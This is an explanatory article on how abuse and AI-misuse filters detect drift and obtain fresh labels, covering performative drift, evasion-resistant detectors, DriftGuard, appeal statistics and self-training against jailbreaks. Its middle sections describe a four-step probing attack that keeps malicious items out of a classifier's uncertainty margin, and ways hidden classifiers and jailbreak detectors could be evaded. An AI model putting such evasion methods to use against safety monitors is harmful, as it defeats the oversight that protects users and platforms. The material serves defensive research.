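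Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial data. Each run had 100,000 items, with a usual trial length of 1,000, and they ran each setting 50 times. Most of their experiments used self-fulfilling loops, in which a certain prediction makes similar items more common. A smaller experiment covered self-defeating loops, in which the prediction makes similar items rarer, and evasion is closer to this kind. In the table, drift strength is how much one prediction changes the weight of a cluster of similar items, where weights start between 0 and 1.

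| Strength of self-defeating drift | Runs in which the method reported performative drift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The method works well when people react strongly, but at the weakest setting it reported drift less often than when there was no drift. Across all the experiments, the false detection rate ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they had set the statistical test so that chance alone should trigger it about 1% of the time for each class. A platform should therefore repeat the experiment before concluding that its filter caused the drift.

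Intrinsic drift caused few false detections. The method performed poorly when sudden changes came more often than the reversals, and Gower-Winter and colleagues warn that a slow change could also cause errors if a cluster of items moved from one group to another during a trial. When paired with a simple threshold classifier, ADWIN detected performative drift at all but the lowest strength, but it couldn't identify the cause. DDM missed it every time because people's reactions didn't make the classifier less accurate in these simulations.

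Nobody has tested CheckerBoard detection on real performative drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no suitable dataset, so they added simulated reactions to three real datasets, on drinking water, loans and credit card fraud. The method detected nearly all drift except the weakest in the water and loan data, but none in the credit card data. Only 0.172% of the credit card transactions were fraudulent, and abuse can be just as rare. At that rate, a window of 100 items, the usual size in these experiments, would contain 0.17 cases on average.

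### The cost of deliberate mistakes

The larger obstacle for an abuse filter is that the platform has to make wrong decisions on purpose. The invented platform from earlier gets 100,000 posts a day, and its filter wrongly flags 990 harmless posts and misses 100 of the 1,000 abusive ones. A checkerboard that blocks half of everything would instead block about 49,500 harmless posts and let through 500 abusive ones.

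Using the checkerboard for only some of the posts reduces the damage, but detection soon fails as the classifier handles a larger share. When Gower-Winter and colleagues gave a quarter of the items to a threshold classifier, the detection rate fell from 100% to 58%. With half the items, it fell to 4%. The classifier caused its own feedback and quickly pushed the data into a stable state, leaving little movement to detect. A finer checkerboard restored the rate to 100% when the classifier handled a quarter of the items, but reached only 12% when it handled half. Even with three quarters of the posts left to the checkerboard, the invented platform would still block about 37,000 harmless posts a day.

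A platform could limit the experiment to posts that contain a few suspected coded terms. This would affect far fewer people, and abuse would be common enough among those posts to measure. But the platform would still knowingly show people insults aimed at them. Users who noticed the reversals could also change their behavior to distort the result, much as simulated attackers have done with ordinary drift detectors. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate misclassification may be infeasible or unethical in some settings, which would need another method.

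### Comments on either side of a threshold

One alternative is to use a threshold that the platform already applies. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, showing them only to people who chose to view all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a second, higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them.

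Comments that score just below and just above a threshold are nearly the same, so comparing what happens after them comes close to a randomized experiment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues were interested in this partly because a real experiment would leave harmful comments online, and malicious users might exploit it. Other systems and user reports also affect what Facebook deletes, so the probability of deletion jumps at the threshold but doesn't go from 0 to 1. The researchers allow for this with a ratio:

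effect of deletion = jump in the outcome / jump in the probability of deletion

For example, if later violations dropped by 0.06 per user at the threshold and the probability of deletion rose by 0.5, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations.

That is close to the actual result for people with no recent violations. Users whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold had on average 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week, and a deletion reduced this by about 0.12. The effect lasted at least four weeks. Users whose comments were deleted also posted less at first, but that effect faded. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on its author's later behavior. This might be because Facebook sends a warning only with a deletion, or because hiding happens at a lower score, where the comments are milder.

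The study concludes that deletion makes people follow the rules more, but it measures rule-breaking by counting the later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. Someone who stopped making threats and someone who learned to phrase them so that the classifier missed them would look the same in that count. Human reviewers could tell the two apart by labelling a random sample of later comments from both sides of the threshold.

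In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment also reduced later violations by other people, by about 0.9 per thread. Evasion doesn't easily explain this, because Facebook gave those people no sign that it had deleted anything, so they had no new reason to disguise their words. More likely, they had one less provocation to answer. If so, the deletions changed what people wrote for the better, which is performative drift but not adversarial drift.

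This method is poorly suited to coded terms because they spread. If one user invents a replacement after a deletion and others copy it, people on both sides of the threshold will use it, and the comparison will show no difference. To study a whole community's vocabulary, a platform could introduce the same update to separate communities at different times. If a blocked term disappeared and new variants appeared shortly after each community's update, the filter would be the likely cause. The later communities would have to wait for the improved filter, but the platform wouldn't need to block harmless posts on purpose.

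## Do drift detectors notice deliberate evasion?

The landslide detector ASSED could retrain early if margin density, the share of posts its classifiers were unsure about, rose. Unlike abuse filters, ASSED had no users trying to fool it. In 2018, Sethi and Kantardzic tested MD3, a margin density detector they had developed, against a simulated attacker. When the attacker attempted a single attack, MD3 raised no alarm on any of four datasets, and its classifier did no better than one that never changed.

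### An attacker who stays out of the margin

Margin density, the share of items with uncertain scores, rises when an attack changes only some of the evidence that a classifier uses. Suppose a phishing filter considers a page's address, links and layout. If scammers copy a bank's layout but keep a suspicious address and suspicious links, the evidence conflicts and the page gets a middling score. If they fix all three, the page gets a low score, well outside the margin. Their old pages scored high, which was also outside the margin, so margin density hardly changes.

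In the original 2017 tests of MD3, Sethi and Kantardzic found that the detector worked with many kinds of classifier. But when they used one that relied on as few features as possible, MD3 detected no drift in a stream of phishing websites, and accuracy stayed at 86.9%, the same as without updates. The classifier used so few features that when they changed, there was little other evidence to conflict with them.

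The attacker in the 2018 experiments has no inside information about the classifier, but it can submit items and observe the decisions. It works in four steps:

1. It starts with one example, submits variations that differ from it more and more, and keeps those that the classifier accepts as legitimate.
2. It trains 50 classifiers of its own on the results, each with half of the features.
3. It discards the items on which these classifiers disagree too much, because the defender's classifier is probably unsure about them too.
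4. It mixes the remaining items and adds small random changes, which gives it as many new ones as it needs.

The third step is there to defeat detectors such as MD3.

Each test stream had 20,000 items, half of them legitimate and half malicious. The attacker began probing after 1,000 items, hid its probes among ordinary malicious items, and attacked after 10,000. The legitimate items never changed. On phishing website data, the classifier with MD3 classified 68.5% of the stream correctly, compared with 68.9% for a classifier without updates and 93.8% for one that received the correct label for every item. On the other three datasets, the accuracy with MD3 was also within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy without updates.

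Those averages understate the failure because they include results from before the attack. If the phishing classifier was about 94% accurate then, an average of 68.9% implies about 44% afterwards. Classifying the unchanged legitimate items correctly would alone account for that 44%, so the classifier must have missed nearly all the malicious ones.

MD3 did somewhat better against five successive attacks, each adjusted to the defender's latest classifier. It signalled drift twice on the phishing data and twice on a dataset of digits, but never on the other two datasets. Its accuracy was 62.4% on phishing and 73.0% on digits, far below the roughly 95% achieved with full labelling.

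Sethi and Kantardzic designed this attacker to avoid the margin, so the experiment shows that such evasion is possible but not that it is common. In their 2017 tests on recorded data, MD3 improved accuracy. On a stream of emails from the SpamAssassin collection, a filter without updates was 67.0% accurate, while one with MD3 reached 92.8%, as good as full labelling, using labels for 12.6% of the emails. On recorded network attacks, MD3 raised accuracy from 79.6% to between 89% and 90%. The senders and attackers may well have been trying to get past some filter, but they could not probe this one.

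How much an evader can probe depends on the filter. A public moderation service, such as OpenAI's, lets anyone test different wordings before posting. On a social media platform, each test is a post that could get the user's account banned.

Users of coded terms may be able to evade a filter without probing it first. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), which describes a large collection of coded political and hateful language, notes that such terms evade hate speech detectors because many also have everyday meanings. One example is "soy", which some people use to call a person or idea liberal and therefore weak. As with "thimble", a filter trained only on the ordinary sense may confidently pass the insult. Choosing a common word can therefore keep a message out of the margin, even if the user has never heard of margin density.

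### Hiding a second classifier

Sethi and Kantardzic's remedy, Predict-Detect, uses two classifiers trained on different features. The first makes all the decisions, so an attacker can probe it. The second stays hidden, and the system raises an alarm when the two start to disagree more often.

They explain the idea with two features, each equal to 1 for legitimate items and 0 for malicious ones. If the visible classifier requires both to be 1, an attacker can discover this by probing and submit (1, 1) items. These look exactly like legitimate items, so neither a drift detector nor a retrained classifier can tell them apart. If the visible classifier checks only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and probing can't reveal that the second feature matters. Many attacks will then have a 0 for the second feature, so a hidden classifier that checks it will disagree with the visible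 one.

A classifier that uses fewer features is easier to evade, but the defender is more likely to notice the evasion and recover from it. This goes against the usual advice to give a classifier as much information as possible.

For real data, the system ranks the features by how well they separate the two classes and assigns them alternately to the two classifiers, so that both get some useful ones. It then tracks the classifiers' disagreement just as MD3 tracks margin density. The alarm threshold here is three standard deviations. After an alarm, people label the next 500 items, and the system retrains both classifiers on them if accuracy has dropped significantly. It can keep the same division of features or rank and divide them again.

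| Accuracy after one simulated attack | No updates | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same division | Predict-Detect, new division | Every item labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 68.9% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| The digits 0 and 8 | 71.9% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Artificial data | 74.2% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% | 95.7% |

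On the phishing data, Predict-Detect needed labels for 4.2% of the stream when it kept the same division of features and 2.5% when it made a new one. The new division was also more accurate on three of the four datasets. But redividing after each attack exposes some hidden features, so a patient attacker could learn about all of them over several rounds. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend keeping the old division while it still works, although they knew of no documented attack of this kind.

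Hiding features lowers accuracy even when nobody is attacking. On the phishing data, a classifier with all 46 features was 96.3% accurate, while the weaker of two classifiers with half the features each was 92.1% accurate. The loss was much smaller on a collection of spam emails with 499 features, where accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.9%. A system can hide a smaller share of the features, but with only 10% hidden, it raised extra false alarms on two datasets.

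A malware study supports building the detector differently from the classifier. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) reports that disguises strong enough to fool a classifier could make files stand out to a separately trained detector. Detectors that measured distance from a decision boundary were easier to evade.

### What could a text filter hide?

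None of the four datasets in the attack tests consists of posts or messages, and text features are harder to divide. A filter that counts words could give half its vocabulary to each classifier. But a modern filter turns the whole post into a vector, and every number in that vector can depend on every word. Changing one word could therefore change both halves of the vector, so an attacker who fools the visible classifier might also fool the hidden one.

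The hidden classifier would therefore do better with information beyond the text, such as the account's past behaviour, its connections to other users and the timing of its posts. Suppose an account sends "thimbles everywhere you look these days" to 40 strangers within an hour. The text classifier classifies the message as a remark about sewing, but one that uses only behaviour could flag it as harassment. If two members of a sewing club exchanged the same sentence, both classifiers would treat it as harmless.

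Classifiers of this kind already exist. *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018) describes a network with one part that processes only text and another that processes only metadata (information about the post and its author). The paper combines them because systems that use both usually outperform text-only systems. A platform that hid the metadata classifier would give up some of that accuracy on every post in return for a better alarm.

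Behavioural signals don't stay secret forever either. The Saudi spammers described earlier had found ways around checks on followers and account age. If a platform uses the hidden signals to suspend accounts, people can start to learn what they are from the suspensions. Disagreement can also rise for innocent reasons, such as a big news event that makes many people write to strangers or a new sharing button that changes when everyone posts. People would still have to label a batch of posts to find the cause.

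AI companies can use a similar comparison to check misuse filters. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to group similar conversations with its AI model Claude. For each group, the system compares the share of conversations flagged by safety classifiers with a separate score for how concerning the conversations are. A group with a high concern score and few flags may contain misuse that the classifiers missed. Groups with low scores and many flags revealed false alarms, including requests for help with résumés and job applications. Users don't see the concern score, so they can't directly test which wordings lower it. But the score is also based on the conversation, so the comparison would miss a disguise that fools both the classifiers and the scoring system.

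Evasion is also hard to detect because abuse is rare, whereas half the items in the main Predict-Detect tests were malicious. Suppose a platform gets a million posts, its two classifiers normally disagree on 5% of them, and 300 abusive posts switch to a coded term. Even if all 300 cause new disagreements, the disagreement rate rises only to 5.03%. The rate's standard error is about 0.02 percentage points, so the rise is too small to trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations.

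Calculating disagreement separately for each common word would help. If "thimble" appears in 600 posts and 300 of them are the new insults, disagreement among those posts could rise from 5% to more than 50%. Software could run this check on the whole vocabulary, correcting for the large number of tests, so nobody would have to guess the word in advance.

Disagreement between classifiers is also useful after an alarm, when people have to decide which posts to label. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on artificial data in which 5% of items were malicious, with a budget of 25 labels for every 500 items. With random sampling, 4% of the batch was malicious and the F-score over the stream was 0.66. When they took up to half of the batch from items on which the classifiers disagreed, 48% of the batch was malicious and the F-score was 0.84. Abuse usually makes up much less than 5% of what a real filter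 sees, so random sampling would do even worse there.

### Drift that no detector of a given kind can find

Like every detector that works without labels, Predict-Detect cannot detect a change in the right labels (Y) if the distribution of what the system can observe about posts (X) stays the same. Margin density, disagreement between classifiers and distances between word frequencies are all calculated from X alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general argument that if P(X) stays the same, the distribution of any such calculation T(X) does too, however much P(Y | X) has changed. In the paper's own tests, changes of this kind left all its label-free measures at exactly zero.

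A hidden metadata classifier can sometimes get around this limit by adding information to X. Even if "thimble" sentences are as common as before, the combinations of sentence and behaviour may be new, which makes an alarm possible again.

Even when P(X) changes, a detector can miss the change because of the windows it compares. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove this for detectors that compare the average distribution in one window with that in another. If the data change but both windows in every pair the detector compares have the same average distribution, it never raises an alarm, whichever distance measure it uses.

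For example, suppose a group uses a coded term only at weekends, and a detector compares the past seven days with the seven days before. Any seven consecutive days contain one Saturday and one Sunday, so the term is equally common in both windows. A five-day window would sometimes include the weekend and sometimes not, so the comparison would show a difference.

The proof also gives a way to check a detector, because Hinder and colleagues work out which patterns escape each scheme of windows. With two adjacent sliding windows of equal length, only patterns that repeat with exactly that length escape. If the detector compares recent data with everything so far, a pattern can escape only if it settles to a constant. Leaving aside random variation, a detector catches every drift if no changing pattern escapes its windows and its distance measure can tell any two distributions apart. Using two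 detectors with different windows helps because a pattern has to escape both.

In 500 simulated runs, adjacent sliding windows missed a repeating pattern when their length matched the pattern's, as the theory predicts, but a growing reference window caught it. This blind spot can be useful. In a search for leaks in a water network, one-day windows mostly detected weekends, while one-week windows filtered out the usual weekly rhythm and mainly detected the leak.

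Abusers would find this hard to exploit, because they would have to know the window length and the pattern goes undetected only if it was there from the start. In the example, the first weekend with the new term would differ from the weekend before, and a sensitive enough detector would notice. The proof therefore doesn't show that a sudden switch of words can go undetected. For a platform, the more practical danger is that a rare term causes too small a change to detect, or that the words themselves haven't changed.

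### Alarms for toxic comments

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) present a newer system that combines several alarms and applies them to actual comments. They argue that an overall measure of change can miss the changes that matter most for safety, such as a rise in attacks on people's religion or ethnicity. Their system tracks seven numbers and compares each with its value on older data.

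Four of the numbers need no human labels. One is the Jensen-Shannon distance between old and new comments, calculated from short sequences of letters. Two come from the filter's output: its average toxicity score and the share of comments it flags. The fourth is the average entropy of its predictions. For a comment with a toxicity probability p,

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, so a rise means the filter has become less certain, much as a rise in margin density does.

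The other three numbers depend on people. Two use human annotations to measure how common and how severe identity attacks are. The third is the number of toxic comments the filter missed as a share of all comments, which requires the true label of each comment. DriftGuard updates the filter if any of the seven numbers exceeds its threshold.

Xin and colleagues tried this in two settings. In the first, they trained a filter on older comments from Civil Comments, a collection with detailed human annotations, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. In the second, they trained a filter on Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, which contains posts that people wrote to be hard for hate speech classifiers.

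| What DriftGuard measures | Human labels needed | Change on Civil Comments | Change on DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new text | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Average entropy | No | +0.007 | +0.219, alarm |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.001 | +0.141, alarm |
| Share of comments flagged | No | −0.001 | +0.165, alarm |
| Share of identity attacks | Yes | +0.033, alarm | Not available |
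| Average severity of identity attacks | Yes | +0.031, alarm | Not available |
| Share of comments toxic and missed | Yes | +0.012, alarm | +0.131, alarm |

On Civil Comments, every alarm came from a metric that depends on human annotations or true labels, and none came from the four label-free metrics. Xin and colleagues present this as evidence that safety-related monitors catch changes that measures of overall text drift miss. It also means a platform without fresh labels would have received no alarms on this dataset.

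The thresholds explain some of the difference. The alarm for missed toxic comments went off at 0.005, while those for entropy and the average score needed a rise of 0.03. But the average score and the share of flagged comments both fell slightly, so their alarms would not have gone off at any threshold for a rise. The drift was also small, and nothing suggests that the commenters were trying to evade this filter.

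DynaHate is closer to deliberate evasion, and three of the four label-free measures raised an alarm on it. This is mildly encouraging, because the filter was less certain about text written to be difficult. However, the writers were not working against this particular filter, and DynaHate differs from the Jigsaw comments in almost every other way, including topics and style. Any of these differences could have caused the alarms. A better test would compare ordinary hateful posts with disguised ones from the same source.

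### Which comments should the update use?

After an alarm, DriftGuard trains the filter on 800 recent comments. It aims for 280 toxic comments with the lowest toxicity scores, 200 low-scoring toxic comments about people's identity, 200 harmless comments with the highest scores, and 120 comments the filter is least certain about. Where identity annotations are missing, other high-ranking comments fill those places. Because this method selects toxic comments that the filter confidently passes, it can include coded insults that ordinary active learning overlooks. But someone has to label the comments before the system can rank them this way.

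The update uses LoRA, which saves computing by leaving the original model unchanged and training only a small set of added numbers. Xin and colleagues compared their selection, called hard-mix, with 800 randomly chosen comments, half toxic and half harmless.

| Data | Update | Recall | Toxic and missed, as printed | Toxic share this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 0.845 | 7.7% | 50% |
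| Civil Comments | Random | 0.850 | 5.0% | 33% |
| Civil Comments | Hard-mix | 0.878 | 6.1% | 50% |
| DynaHate | None | 0.711 | 15.9% | 55% |
| DynaHate | Random | 0.817 | 7.9% | 43% |
| DynaHate | Hard-mix | 0.852 | 8.1% | 55% |

Hard-mix had the highest recall on both datasets. Yet in the printed figures, the random update left fewer toxic comments undetected, which can't be right if all three filters faced the same test. The share of comments that are toxic and missed equals (1 − recall) × the share that are toxic, so dividing the printed figure by 1 − recall gives the toxic share, shown in the last column. The random rows don't match the others.

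Either the random updates had different test sets or the printed figures are wrong. For Civil Comments, an error is more likely, because the accuracy and F-score in the same row fit a test set that is half toxic. If so, the random update missed about 7.5% instead of 5.0%, and hard-mix was better on this measure too.

Xin and colleagues also compared the updated filters with one that was not updated, but the thresholds were chosen on different data. They set the updated filters' thresholds on labelled comments from the new data, aiming for a recall of 0.85, while the other filter kept a threshold chosen on the old data. Part of the gain in recall may therefore come from the new threshold, which a platform could set without retraining the filter.

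The false positive rates here are calculated from the printed accuracy. On Civil Comments, the filter wrongly flagged about 21% of harmless comments both before and after the hard-mix update, but caught 3 percentage points more of the toxic ones after it, a real but modest improvement. On DynaHate, recall rose from 71% to 85%, while the false positive rate rose from about 63% to 71%. The update probably improved the filter somewhat, since recall rose by more than the false positive rate, but a filter that flags 71% of harmless posts is of little use. A fair test would also reset the old filter's threshold on the new data and compare the two filters at the same false positive rate.

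True labels are missing in live use, so Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews by moderators, rough automatic labels or disagreement between models instead. In their experiments, every label was available immediately. For DynaHate, they used 3,000 labelled posts, half to set the threshold and half to choose the 800 for training.

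## Where can fresh labels come from?

The landslide detector's labels came from rain gauges, earthquake records and news articles, sources that the people posting could not change. No instrument records what someone meant by "thimble", so a platform retraining its filter has to get labels from people, from the consequences of a post or prompt, or from the filter itself.

| Source of labels | Delay | Cost | Coverage | Can monitored users influence it? |
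|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Minutes to days | High for every item | Whatever the platform sends to reviewers | Only by using codes that reviewers don't know |
| User reports | Until a reader notices and complains | Low, plus the cost of checking | Items that some reader objects to | Yes, with false reports |
| Appeals | Until the user objects and someone reviews the case | One review per appeal | Mostly items the filter flagged | Yes, they choose what to appeal |
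| Confirmed fraud and account takedowns | Weeks to months | High for every investigation | Cases that investigators have time for | Less, if the evidence is independent of their words |
| The filter's own labels | None | Computing only | Everything | Yes, by fooling the filter |
| Testing what a prompt makes a model do | Short | Several model runs per suspicious prompt | Reusable jailbreaks that work | Only with difficulty, since the jailbreak still has to work |

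### Reviewers see what the filter sends them

Card fraud is a useful comparison because fraudsters also change their behaviour and labels are also scarce. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system whose investigators can check only about 100 alerts a day. A classifier ranks transactions by risk, and the investigators contact the cardholders for those at the top. The classifier therefore determines which new examples the next classifier will learn from, and if it gives a new kind of fraud a low score, no investigator sees it.

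Random checks would avoid this bias but, as with rare abuse, would find very little. Only about 0.2% of the transactions in the study were fraudulent, and Carcillo and colleagues conclude that choosing every check at random is impractical for any real system. Instead, a bank can reserve a few of its 100 daily checks for transactions that the classifier doesn't rank highly. Each of these checks probably means missing a fraud the bank would otherwise have caught, but gives it a chance of discovering a new one.

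They also describe a way to get harmless examples that takes almost no work: pick unlabelled transactions at random and assume they are genuine. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, about 2 in 1,000 of these labels are wrong. An abuse filter could learn from random unflagged posts in the same way, but the errors would be concentrated where they do the most damage. In the earlier example, 300 of the 600 posts containing "thimble" were insults, so the assumption would be wrong for half of those posts, even though it would be right for nearly all posts on the platform.

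Human checks can be quick. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), investigators take between a few minutes and several days to verify an alert, depending on its risk. To use both these fast labels and slower, more complete ones, Carcillo and colleagues combine two classifiers:

P(fraud) = w × P_delayed + (1 − w) × P_feedback

The delayed classifier learns from old transactions whose labels have settled, and the feedback classifier learns from the investigators' latest answers. With a lower w, the system adapts faster but relies more on the small, biased set of transactions that investigators checked. An abuse filter could combine its moderators' latest decisions with older, better-checked labels in the same way. Neither set of labels helps with a coded term if the moderators don't know what it means, as with "Suédois" in the French forums.

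### Reports and appeals correct different mistakes

User reports can reveal abuse that a filter missed, but only if someone notices it. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that a transaction that raised no alert gets a reliable label only if the customer reports it, perhaps days later, and that some customers rarely check their statements. The targets of a coded insult may not recognize it, and the people who do are often the ones using it. A group can also report its critics' harmless posts, so a platform has to check reports before training on them.

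Misuse filters get even fewer labels from user reports. Usually only the person who asked for an AI model's answer reads it, and someone who wanted harmful advice has no reason to complain about receiving it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports and automatic detection as the two ways of finding violations, but only for the services that the EU law covers.

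Appeals mostly correct false positives, because people appeal when a platform has removed their post or closed their account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42% of Tumblr users' appeals in the second half of 2025.

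In the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The true share of wrongful bans could be well above 0.4%, since many people probably open another account or give up. If the company trained a filter on every ban that nobody had overturned, it would be treating about 11 million unappealed bans as correct without checking them.

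Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous half-year, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. The company may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Some bans were for use from unsupported countries or other breaches of the terms of service, so the totals are a poor measure of a misuse filter's accuracy.

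Even a successful appeal doesn't always mean that the post was harmless. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many cases that the independent Dublin body decided for the user by default because the platform never sent the disputed content. Training on those outcomes would label unreviewed posts as harmless. The centre also hears complaints about content that platforms left up. Courthouse News reports that the centre repeatedly found hateful posts that should have come down, so appeals by people who report posts can supply some examples of missed abuse.

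### Fraud losses and closed accounts

On a commercial platform, the closest equivalent to a rain gauge is a record of stolen money. If a scammer describes a fake investment in new words, victims' bank records still show their losses. A platform could use confirmed losses to find the messages that preceded them, much as the landslide detector used a news story to find posts about the same town.

The delay is much longer than for landslides, though. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports a delay of weeks to months, and investigators have time for only some of the cases. A label that arrives after two months may describe wording that the scammers have already dropped. The label is still useful if they return to that wording or if the filter can learn something more general from it. Most abuse, such as insults, leaves no financial record to provide a label.

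Account takedowns cover more kinds of abuse but are harder to use as labels. A takedown applies to the whole account, and someone banned for harassment may also have posted hundreds of harmless messages. A takedown also may not be independent evidence. If the platform closed the account because its filter had flagged several posts, training on the takedown only feeds the filter's own output back into it. Takedowns based on payment records or shared devices are more valuable because they can contradict the filter.

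### When a filter labels its own training data

Self-training avoids delays and labelling costs by treating the filter's own predictions as correct. The best evidence for it in misuse filters comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on human labels from the first month only. Each week after that, the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained a new one on all the data so far.

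The detector was a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, an open language model. With no retraining, it missed 4.2% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly self-training, which retrains the detector on its own labels, cut this to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining with the correct label for every prompt. In the last month of data, monthly self-training worked as well as weekly self-training.

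This success depended on the set-up. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks caught when Piet and colleagues changed one thing at a time, or two things in the fifth row.

| Set-up | False positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human labels | 0.1% | 95.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| One month of human labels | 1% | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| One week of human labels | 1% | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
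| One week of human labels | 0.3% | 95.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| One week, retrained monthly | 0.3% | 95.5 | 95.6 | 99.8 |
| One month, retrained on only the least certain half of the new data | 1% | 98.0 | 97.8 | Not tested |
| One month, a model a third of the size | 1% | 93.5 | 94.6 | 99.7 |
| One month, retraining only the model's final layer | 1% | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |

With only one week of human labels, self-training caught slightly fewer jailbreaks than no retraining at a false positive rate of 1%, but more at 0.3%. It couldn't reach 0.1%. The half-point difference at 1% means little, because it comes from a single run, and the detector without retraining had varied by about two points over repeated runs of the main experiment. The gap between retraining on the filter's own labels and retraining on correct ones is more informative. It was over two points with one week of human labels and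 about five with the smaller model, so self-training was not a substitute for human labeling in those cases.

The data were also easier to classify than live traffic. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, texts that a user can combine with any harmful request. Piet and colleagues took them from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. For each day, a program drew ten templates, half the time favouring those with the most votes and half the time those gaining votes fastest, and added a different harmful request to each. Each template appeared about 40 times on average, so once a detector recognized a template, it had many near-copies to learn from. Most of the other 900 or so jailbreaks were real examples from online forums, and the researchers had checked them by hand.

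Jailbreaks were also common, at about one for every five harmless prompts. If only 1,000 prompts in a million were jailbreaks, a detector that labeled all million with the best error rates in the table would correctly label 997 jailbreaks but also mislabel 999 harmless prompts, so about half of its new jailbreak examples would be wrong. In the *JailbreaksOverTime* data, the same error rates would make only about one in 200 wrong. We can't tell from this experiment whether self-training would still work under the harder conditions.

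Finally, Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't try to get around it. The jailbreak templates changed partly because AI companies had made their models resistant to older ones, but no one wrote them to defeat this detector. The result shows that self-training can follow gradual changes in jailbreaks, but not that it can keep up with people who respond to each update of the detector.

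### Small steps and sudden jumps

In theory, self-training, which trains a new classifier on the old one's labels, can keep up with gradual change. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies a classifier that separates two classes with a gap between them. If every item moves by less than that gap, most items stay on the correct side of the boundary. The classifier labels those items correctly, and a new classifier trained on the labels can move the boundary to follow them. If the items jump across the boundary, the labels are wrong and retraining makes the mistake permanent.

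Let ρ be the furthest any item moves in one step, and 1/R the distance that the classifier tries to keep between the boundary and the data. With unlimited data and classes that a straight boundary can separate perfectly, Kumar and colleagues prove that

new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − ρR) × old loss

where loss measures how many items are wrong or too close to the boundary. If items move by half the available distance, ρR is 0.5 and the limit on the loss quadruples at each step. A loss of 0.1% could then grow to as much as 25.6% after four rounds. This is a worst case, but the researchers also construct examples where the loss really does grow exponentially. A classifier that starts with few errors can therefore afford more rounds of self-training, which fits the difference that Piet and colleagues found between a week and a month of human labels.

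Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on school portraits. They trained a classifier to tell male from female students in photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the latest photographs raised the second figure to 77%, while self-training in steps through the years between raised it to 84%.

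They also tried a different kind of gradual change, in which the share of new images grew while the images themselves stayed the same. Self-training in steps didn't help. A coded term can spread the same way. The share of people using "thimble" as an insult may grow slowly over a year, but each post contains either the old insult or the new one, and nothing in between. The filter may give both the first post with the new insult and the thousandth a score of 0.02. Self-training depends on how much new abuse resembles abuse the filter already recognizes, and a slow spread doesn't guarantee any resemblance.

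Piet and colleagues' detector failed in this way on two families of computer-generated jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, that were missing from its training data. It caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that made a model give a harmful answer. If it had labelled the prompts it missed as harmless and learned from them, more retraining would not have helped.

Malware detection has a longer record, and malware writers regularly change their programs to avoid it. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) tested self-training on five collections of malicious and harmless files. On one collection of Android apps, a classifier's F-score was 0.45 without updates, 0.57 when it was retrained on its own labels, and 0.68 with correct labels. On a second Android collection, a neural network scored 0.57, 0.77 and 0.89 under the same conditions. Self-training recovered a good part of the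 lost accuracy on both Android collections, but it did not match human labels as it had with the jailbreaks.

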